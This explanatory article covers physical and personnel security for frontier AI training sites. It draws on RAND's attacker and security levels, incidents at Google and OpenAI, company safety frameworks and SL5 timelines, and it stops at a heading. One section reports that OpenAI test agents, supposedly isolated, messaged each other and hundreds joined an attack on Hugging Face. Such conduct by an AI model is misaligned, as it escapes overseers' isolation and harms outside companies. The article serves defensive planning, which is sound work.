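# Physical and personnel security for frontier AI training sites

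## What a frontier AI training site holds and who wants to steal it

A frontier AI model is at least as capable as the best models that exist when it is developed. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models in data centres full of specialised chips, and their researchers study and adjust the models from offices connected to those data centres. Together, the data centres and offices make up a training site. Physical security covers the site's buildings, doors, machines and portable devices, while personnel security covers the people who work there, from hiring to departure.

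Banks and weapons laboratories have long needed both physical and personnel security. A training site differs from them because its most valuable asset is a file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not discover the theft for months, if ever.

### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called model weights. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. The final weights encode what the model can do, and anyone who has them can run it.

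Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). The report concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything costly about a model, including computing power, data and improvements in technique. Someone who steals the weights avoids having to pay for all of this to reproduce them from scratch.

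Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what a frontier model costs now, but they still show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word; four of them make about three words). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Copying the weights costs even less. RAND estimates that the weights of a model like GPT-4 take up terabytes, which ordinary hard drives can hold. To run the model, the thief also needs chips and a description of its architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, which the thief may be able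 to infer from the structure of the weights.

The size of the file helps the defender somewhat, because terabytes take time to move across a network and a company can watch for a transfer that large or slow it down. A secret short enough to state in a sentence doesn't have this protection.

### Where the copies are

A company that wants to guard its weights has to know where they are, which is hard because they are used in several places. RAND considered five environments. The training cluster produces the weights and holds them. Researchers load them to run experiments and to fine-tune them, which means training them a little further for a particular purpose. Staff use the model internally. Customers use it over the internet through serving machines, which also hold the weights. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

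Training runs also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Backups accumulate, and researchers forget to delete temporary copies. RAND treats such leftovers as a separate route for theft because the security team may not know they exist. It cites an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million people. *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this will probably become less common.

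When RAND (2024) announced its report, it listed centralising all copies of model weights on a few monitored systems among the first measures laboratories should take. It said that none of these measures was widely used at the time and that all were feasible within a year.

### What else the site holds

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that go into building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to cover them. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen technique can therefore greatly reduce the hardware a thief needs to reach the same performance.

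Stolen weights are a finished model, ready to run. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can apply it to every later model as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen the method before publication would still have needed a model to use it on, but could have improved any model it went on to train. Insights are also much harder to secure than weights, because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most important could be explained in a phone call.

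Training data is a less attractive target for theft, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others. The bigger worry is that someone will alter it.

Cryptographic keys are short secrets that unlock encrypted files or prove a user's identity. Many experts told RAND that side channels (unintended signals such as a machine's electrical emissions or sound) carry too little data to leak a whole set of weights. A key is short enough to leak this way, and RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with about $3,000 of equipment. A thief who has both the key and an encrypted copy of the weights can decrypt the weights.

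Thieves also want the equipment itself, because chips and servers can be resold. At one Chicago data centre, attackers incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers in the site's fourth break-in in two years. For a training site, resale value is probably a smaller concern than leaked secrets. A drive that the company threw away without wiping may still hold secrets, and a machine that someone modified before delivery may send them out later.

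### Theft, tampering and sabotage

An attacker can steal, tamper with or sabotage these assets. Theft means taking a copy. Tampering means changing the weights, data or code so that the model behaves differently, perhaps only in circumstances the attacker chose. Sabotage means destroying or disabling assets such as the chips, the power supply or the saved checkpoints. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* treats theft and alteration of weights together and lists copied models, degraded performance and targeted attacks as possible results.

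Defences against theft and sabotage only partly overlap. Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable, but it doesn't help a data centre that has lost its cooling. Keeping spare copies is the obvious remedy for sabotage, but it gives thieves more to steal. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, so its ratings do not measure how well a site would withstand tampering or sabotage.

Sabotage has since become a higher priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank areas of work. A national strategy to deter states from "theft or sabotage" of critical AI assets ranked first in importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose a conflict of interest because they work for a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, but the firm does not sell deterrence strategies.

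### Why theft matters

The most direct concern is that a stolen model can be used without its safeguards. According to the international scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and train the model to refuse. Someone who runs a stolen copy on private machines avoids the filtering and monitoring, and can weaken the refusals with further training. The developer cannot withdraw or repair the copy.

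Military and criminal users have an obvious interest in stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own analyses, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. A company has some chance of noticing these users and cutting them off if they go through its service, but none if they run stolen weights themselves.

After a theft, the company that paid for the training could also lose its lead, and perhaps so could its country. An essay published by the think tank IFP, written by people who also worked on the RAND report, argues for the highest level of protection because AI is becoming part of the American economy, defence and critical infrastructure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with reportedly a tenth of the computing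 power, partly through better algorithms. That is evidence of how useful good techniques are to a country short of chips, though not of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, while analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

How much of this harm a theft would cause is disputed. The argument also doesn't apply to models whose weights the developer has published, since guarding one copy of a public file has no benefit.

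### The attackers, and five levels of defence

RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 report, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It used the interviews and published cases to build two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) ranks attackers by skill, money, time and state support. Security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank defences by which of those attackers they would probably stop.

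| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
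| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely" thwart their attackers, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. It wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The scale does not include insiders, meaning people who misuse legitimate access, until OC3, so a company at SL2 may meet ordinary standards and still lack an effective defense against a dishonest employee. The scale also assumes a foreign state working in secret. RAND adds that companies will find it much harder to protect their systems in countries whose own intelligence services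 have a history of using state power at home.

The report then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, ranging from mass phishing emails to military takeover. It groups them into nine categories. Some are familiar from any office: running malicious code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that checks them, or bypassing it through a forgotten copy. One category is specific to AI and includes reconstructing a model from its answers to many questions. The others are eavesdropping and similar access to networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.

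RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its announcement gives one of the results as percentages. An amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software and hardware that a model depends on, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 percent chance.

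These numbers are expert judgements rather than measurements, and RAND describes them as a rough centre of mass of opinion, not an average. The experts were considering an ordinary technology company with only basic protection, so the 80 percent does not apply to a hardened site. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker a step closer to the weights, even if the attacker did not obtain them. The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical intrusion, suppliers and human intelligence. The estimates are therefore least reliable in the areas that matter most for physical and personnel security, though the experts generally agreed that the risk from insiders was significant.

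The estimates for amateurs are probably out of date too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test of Anthropic's coding agent on hacking exercises that people had generally struggled with even when they had AI help. The prompts were simple and contained no real cyber expertise, yet the agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. This doesn't show that it could break into a company with a security team, but a scale that ranks attackers partly by skill will need adjusting if anyone can rent the skill. Gekker and colleagues go further and recommend studying cases in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, a kind of attacker missing from the 2024 scale.

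### Why one plan has to cover everything

In most companies, different departments look after the network, the building, hiring and purchasing. An attacker will take whichever route is easiest, regardless of which department is responsible for it. RAND concludes that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

An attack in one category can also enable an attack in another. A USB cable with a hidden chip costs about $180 and can give an outsider remote control of a computer, so a visitor who gets five minutes at a desk may get into the network. Cameras and electronic locks are also computers, and someone who hacks them can open the building. Encryption gives limited protection against physical access, because an intruder can plant a device that waits for an authorised user to type the password.

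The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz used all of these routes at once. The malware exploited at least four software flaws unknown to the defenders, but it also had to reach the plant's control systems. According to Yahoo News reporting cited by RAND, the attackers set up several front companies and compromised five suppliers to get a single mechanic into the plant with a USB device. A better firewall would not have stopped the mechanic, but better contractor checks or an enforced ban on outside devices might have.

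### Security controls

Departments that plan security together need a common way to write down what each must do. The usual unit is the security control, a specified safeguard such as a locked entry or a background check. The best-known catalogue of controls is Special Publication 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which published the fifth revision in September 2020. The catalogue groups controls into families and gives each one a code. For example, PE-3 is physical access control and PS-3 is personnel screening. It also includes rules for passwords, so one document covers physical, personnel and computer security.

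An organisation chooses security controls from a catalogue, and an overlay is a selection of those controls adapted to a particular use. RAND's 2024 report uses its own categories and calls its lists of measures benchmarks rather than a standard, but others have since written controls for particular levels, including SL3. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the top level, is an overlay on SP 800-53 with 43 controls in 10 families and a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because a developer has to start on these years ahead to have them in place by then.

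## Known thefts, spying and break-ins at AI companies

RAND's ratings of attackers rest largely on expert judgement. Real incidents are the obvious check on them, but only a handful are public. One of these, in which a Google engineer copied files for almost a year, has gone through a full criminal trial. Most information about the others comes from unproven criminal charges, company statements and unnamed sources.

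### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputing systems. According to the Justice Department's account, reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The original charges mentioned more than 500 files, and a later indictment mentioned more than 1,000. Prosecutors showed the jury over 2,000 pages. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer.

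The files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. He was not charged with taking model weights.

Ding was also looking for work in China. Prosecutors said that Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that refers to Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding told Google about neither company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was working from his office.

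The uploads continued for nearly a year despite Google's controls on outgoing data. This may be partly because the files went to Google's own cloud service, where an upload by a Google engineer would look less odd than one to an outside server. The badge trick worked because a card reader identifies the card and not the person holding it. Comparing the entry log with Ding's travel, or with the places his laptop connected from, could have revealed the mismatch.

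A federal grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). By his trial in January 2026, he faced seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The jury convicted him on all fourteen. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026).

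Less than seven months later, on 20 August, a federal judge threw out that part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The timing weakened the prosecution's case, because Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after most of the copying. Articles from early 2026 that describe him as a convicted spy are therefore out of date.

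The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that the sentence also included more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). A sentence of under a year probably won't deter many engineers who have an executive job waiting abroad, so companies can't rely much on the courts to prevent theft.

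### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Employees often used the room to discuss research, product plans and business development. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, allegedly entered the room himself to plant the recorder, whereas Ding allegedly had someone else badge in for him. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

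No camera covered the room at that point. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. These details come from the criminal complaint, which The Korea Times describes in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him coming in and looking behind the television. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

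A routine check found the recorder, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that relays reporting by the Financial Times. A camera quietly added afterwards gave investigators far better evidence than footage from a corridor. But control over access to the room failed, since an engineer with no business there could walk in. Prosecutors say he also used the company's internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials.

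OpenAI fired Alfozan and said that "at this time" it had no indication that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. These are all files, so this list does not cover any speech a recorder may have captured.

Prosecutors have since told the court that investigators found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors also say that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, made AI-generated transcripts and photographed a confidential partnership document.

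These figures don't fit easily with a recorder that had been in place for only 48 hours, and prosecutors date the OpenAI recordings to the whole of September. If the prosecutors are right, Alfozan had been recording for weeks before the routine check found anything, either with another device or from an earlier hiding place.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, a much narrower accusation than the press coverage suggests. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years, and he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers portray him as an overcurious tinkerer. Prosecutors point to his contacts with the Saudi communications minister and other officials, but in November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, one of them told the court that Alfozan had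 trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel reports both statements in *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Much of the case so far has concerned whether Alfozan should await trial in jail. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). Before his arrest, Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, though his lawyer pointed out that he also had a US naturalisation interview on 6 November. Prosecutors cited the case of two Twitter employees accused of helping Saudi officials. A jury convicted one in 2022, but the other had left the country before anyone could charge him.

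Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, set Alfozan's trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). The defence plans to ask for a delay. Later in November, Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the hearing on that request to 3 December. KQED also captions the 5 October footage as showing Alfozan planting the recorder, but staff had found the recorder behind the television five days earlier, so the footage can't show that one being planted.

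### Outsiders who reached messages and code

Ding and Alfozan both had jobs that gave them authorized access. In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. According to a Reuters story that NDTV republished, OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack messaging channels that were open to the whole company.

If that is right, the barriers between Slack and the more sensitive systems held, but channels open to every employee contained details of GPT-4 worth stealing. Engineers explain their work to each other in chat, and the service keeps those explanations searchable. An intruder who takes over one ordinary account may be able to read months of them.

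Two security firms say they got into AI companies in 2026. One of them, Hacktron AI, said that in July three of its researchers, with help from an Anthropic model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach internal systems, including the repository that holds much of the company's code. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. By headcount, a team of three ranks near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers, yet it reached source code at OpenAI, which describes itself as one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

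The other claim is harder to assess. In late October a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a much milder breach, saying the data accessed included some business contact information and a set of basic user account records. That may not be a full list, so it doesn't rule out access to the Slack channels. The claim about model details remains unconfirmed. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters, and a young security company gains publicity from a famous victim.

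### The warnings inside OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. When OpenAI announced that it had found the recorder, several former employees said they were not surprised.

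Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have discouraged snooping, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers stress-test new models.

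Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, put the worry more bluntly in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the intrusion that year. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. It said that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026.

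The critics are unnamed, and people who lost an argument at work may remember it as more one-sided than it was. But the two accounts are compatible on the central point, because OpenAI disputes how much the shared repository contains, not how many employees can read it. Hacktron's break-in suggests that outsiders could reach it too. The reassignment of engineers, if the source is right about it, suggests that more than minor repairs remained. None of this shows that the weights were poorly protected, since the complaints are mostly about code, documents and tools.

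### OpenAI's own agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely source until 20 July. A site that relies on isolation to keep its weights in has to consider that the model itself may get past that isolation, in addition to the intruders and employee theft that designers usually worry about.

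### Lawsuits, suppliers and arson

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing two former Apple employees of taking or using confidential information for OpenAI's hardware projects. OpenAI denies the accusation and filed counterclaims on 27 November. It says that an engineer who left Apple, spent six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple had sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) reports that one of the documents was 76 pages long and that Apple denies using the engineer to obtain OpenAI's secrets. No court has found that either company stole anything.

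The suit is about consumer devices rather than models, but a departing employee with a phone could use the alleged method just as well to steal a description of a training technique, without breaking in.

OpenAI also alleges that Apple pressed their shared suppliers to disclose their OpenAI projects and identify the staff working on them. One supplier reportedly moved OpenAI's work to a night shift. Apple denies trying to impede competition. Nobody in the dispute claims that a supplier let in an intruder or shipped a machine with something hidden in it. But the claims show how much a supplier can know about a customer's plans, and a training site has suppliers for its chips, cooling, power and cleaning.

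Some attackers want to harm people or property rather than steal information. In April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, allegedly travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. Federal prosecutors say he threw a Molotov cocktail at a residence and tried to set fire to a related business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). RAND's scale of attackers leaves out people like this, but site guards have to plan for them.

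### What the lack of a known weight theft can show

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the later cases described here is a confirmed theft of weights either. Hacktron says it accessed code, Cathedral says it accessed messages, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations.

Hearing of no thefts is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a thief has already taken a frontier model's weights at 20 percent. Hearing of no such theft should lower that estimate to about 2 percent if there was a nine in ten chance that it would become public, but only to about 18 percent if the chance was one in ten.

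How likely a theft of model weights is to be discovered depends on the thief. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or charge for access, and customers might recognise the model from its answers. An activist would publish the weights. The lack of any known case is therefore decent evidence that thefts by criminals or activists are rare or haven't happened. An intelligence service would run the model on its own machines and say nothing, so outsiders can learn very little about thefts by states from the public record.

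The public usually learns of a theft only after someone at the company notices it, works out what was taken, and tells the authorities or the press. A government may then keep the matter secret to protect its own sources. In Ding's case, 22 months passed between the first upload and the first indictment, even though he was copying files to an account in his own name.

The known cases probably make thieves look clumsier than they are. Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his own ID, but a more careful person might have left nothing for security staff to find. Criminal charges also undercount spying, because prosecutors have to prove that the thief knew who would benefit. They failed to prove this with Ding and have not tried to with Alfozan.

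The lack of known weight thefts is not evidence of hidden ones. Weights are large, companies have reason to watch them more closely than chat messages, and the simplest explanation may be that no thefts have happened. Even if none have, that wouldn't show that the defences are good. Capable states may have seen little reason to risk an operation when developers publish the weights of other strong models, and that could change if the gap between published and guarded models widens.

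A company can interpret a lack of known thefts better than the public can, but only if it has been looking for them. If it logs every read of the weights and every large transfer, and regularly checks that a staged theft sets off an alarm, then a year without alarms is evidence that nobody took the weights. Without such logs, a year with a theft would look the same as a year without one.

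## Deciding how much security a site needs, and by when

Secure buildings take years to finish, so a developer has to decide how well to protect a site without waiting for a confirmed theft. It has to list what the site holds, name the strongest attacker it wants to resist, and pick the security level that matches. Then it has to work back from the date it will need that level to find when work must start.

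### From assets to a level

The list should cover more than the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also includes research code, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, since a rival could use the answers to imitate or reverse engineer the model. It calls the models that need the highest protection "covered models" and leaves each developer to set the capability threshold. For each item on the list, the developer has to decide whether it fears a leak, tampering or loss.

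The choice of what to protect against affects the building's design. A site that protects only weights and keys needs a different part of the US government's construction rules for secret facilities than one that also guards against sabotage or the theft of techniques. For example, soundproof walls help prevent people outside from overhearing conversations about techniques, but they do little to stop the theft of terabytes of weights.

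To identify the attacker, the developer has to ask who would gain most from each asset and whether they could steal it. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind expects groups with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model that could help people use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thinks those groups are unlikely to pose as serious a threat of theft as an OC3 attacker, so it recommends protection somewhat above SL2. A model that can automate AI research is most dangerous in the hands of someone with a lot of computing power, and Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for it.

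The argument about weapons is incomplete because whoever steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. A crime syndicate could sell them to a group that could never have broken in, or an activist could publish them. A developer should therefore consider who could steal the asset and pass it on, which will often mean choosing a higher security level.

Different assets usually need different levels of security. The developer can protect the whole site to the highest level required, but it is usually cheaper to put the most sensitive assets in a separate area with stronger protection. The SL5 standard does this by placing enclaves for model weights inside a larger protected network.

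### Working back from 2028 or 2029

A developer might plausibly want SL5 by the end of 2028. The SL5 standard is mainly for a company close to fully automating its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit effort behind the standard, wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the aim as three to six months.

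Counting back six months from the end of 2028 gives July 2028. Anything that takes longer than six months has to be in place by then. For a developer that begins in January 2027, the time available looks like this:

| SL5 needed by | Latest start of activation | Time left for the slow work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2027 | 6 months |
| 1 January 2029 | 1 July 2028 | 18 months |
| 1 January 2030 | 1 July 2029 | 30 months |

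The slow parts are the building, the hardware and the workforce. Times will vary by site, so these figures are invented. Suppose a secure building takes 24 months, a new chip 36 and vetting a full team 12, and all three start in January 2027. The team is ready in January 2028, with half a year to spare. The building opens in January 2029 and reaches SL5 that July, which misses the 2028 target but meets the 2029 one. The new chip arrives in January 2030, too late for either target.

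This developer could run its most capable model at SL4 for the missing half-year, or delay the model. It probably can't upgrade an ordinary building instead because, according to the standard, developers cannot retrofit these capabilities at short notice.

The developer has even less control over the chips. Hardware security features take years to develop, and a customer that wants to influence them has to talk to the chip maker while it is still designing the chip. One weakness is that an attacker could combine permitted operations to leak data. The standard suggests a fix that doesn't depend on the chip maker, which is to restrict the chips to operations the developer has checked cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This may make the system more complicated to build and run.

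A developer needs to know how it will train its models before it buys land. Each weight enclave must be inside a single facility, and staff must carry any transfer above the outgoing data limit on encrypted physical media. Under these requirements, a developer that trains one model across several distant data centres may no longer be able to do so.

Staffing also affects when the building can open. Only people with the standard's highest clearance, SenL-5, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, so a finished building is of little use until enough staff hold that clearance. The standard doesn't settle whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5. If private vetting isn't enough, the developer may need a classified contract or a new law, and it doesn't control the timing of either.

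The developer also has to decide what will start the six-month period. It has to act on a forecast, because if it waits until tests confirm that a model can automate research, that model will spend six months below SL5. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are a version of this, meant to show when a model may reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. Some forecasts will be wrong, but slowing research for some months after a false alarm is better than risking theft of the weights by acting too late.

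Preparing for SL5 can make sense even for a developer that doubts it will ever need it, because preparing keeps the option open. Construction and vetting cost money from the start, but most of the slowdown in research begins only when the developer activates SL5.

Activating the higher security level can't undo earlier leaks. Someone who copied the weights or learned a training method in 2027 will still have it in 2029. The developer therefore needs to meet a lower level until then, and SL3 is the obvious minimum because it is the first level meant to stop insiders.

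### What three company frameworks require

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework that ties safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

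Anthropic calls its current safeguards ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a level on its own scale that does not correspond to RAND's SL3.

| Company | What the model can do | Security attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Company plan: maintain or improve ASL-3. Industry recommendation: precautions against opportunistic theft |
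| Anthropic | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Company plan: at least ASL-3, covering more uses. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Company plan: ambitious security research and central logs of AI development. Industry recommendation: roughly SL4 |
| Google DeepMind | Add to expected severe harm from weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation | Level 2+ |
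| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerate AI progress | Level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities | Level 4 |
| OpenAI | Reach a "High" threshold | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | Reach a "Critical" threshold | Safeguards during development too |

Google DeepMind's framework matches capabilities to RAND's levels most directly, though it adopts RAND's goals and not its lists of measures. Level 2+ adds protection to SL2 against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduced this level, which raised the standard for misuse risks.

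The framework also lets Google DeepMind go ahead without the recommended security level if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because its security matches what others apply to similar models. The framework says that SL4 for automated research "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". If every company took this view, each could justify its own weak security by pointing to that of the others.

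OpenAI requires a model that reaches its High threshold to have safeguards before customers get it, which gives the company some time after training. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the site has to be ready while the model is still in training.

This became a practical problem in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. Google DeepMind recommends only level 2+ for a model that greatly helps with cyber attacks, arguing that automated defences and social adaptation make the cost of more security hard to justify. Although their thresholds aren't identical, the two companies clearly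 disagree about how much protection a strong hacking model needs.

### Anthropic's rewrite

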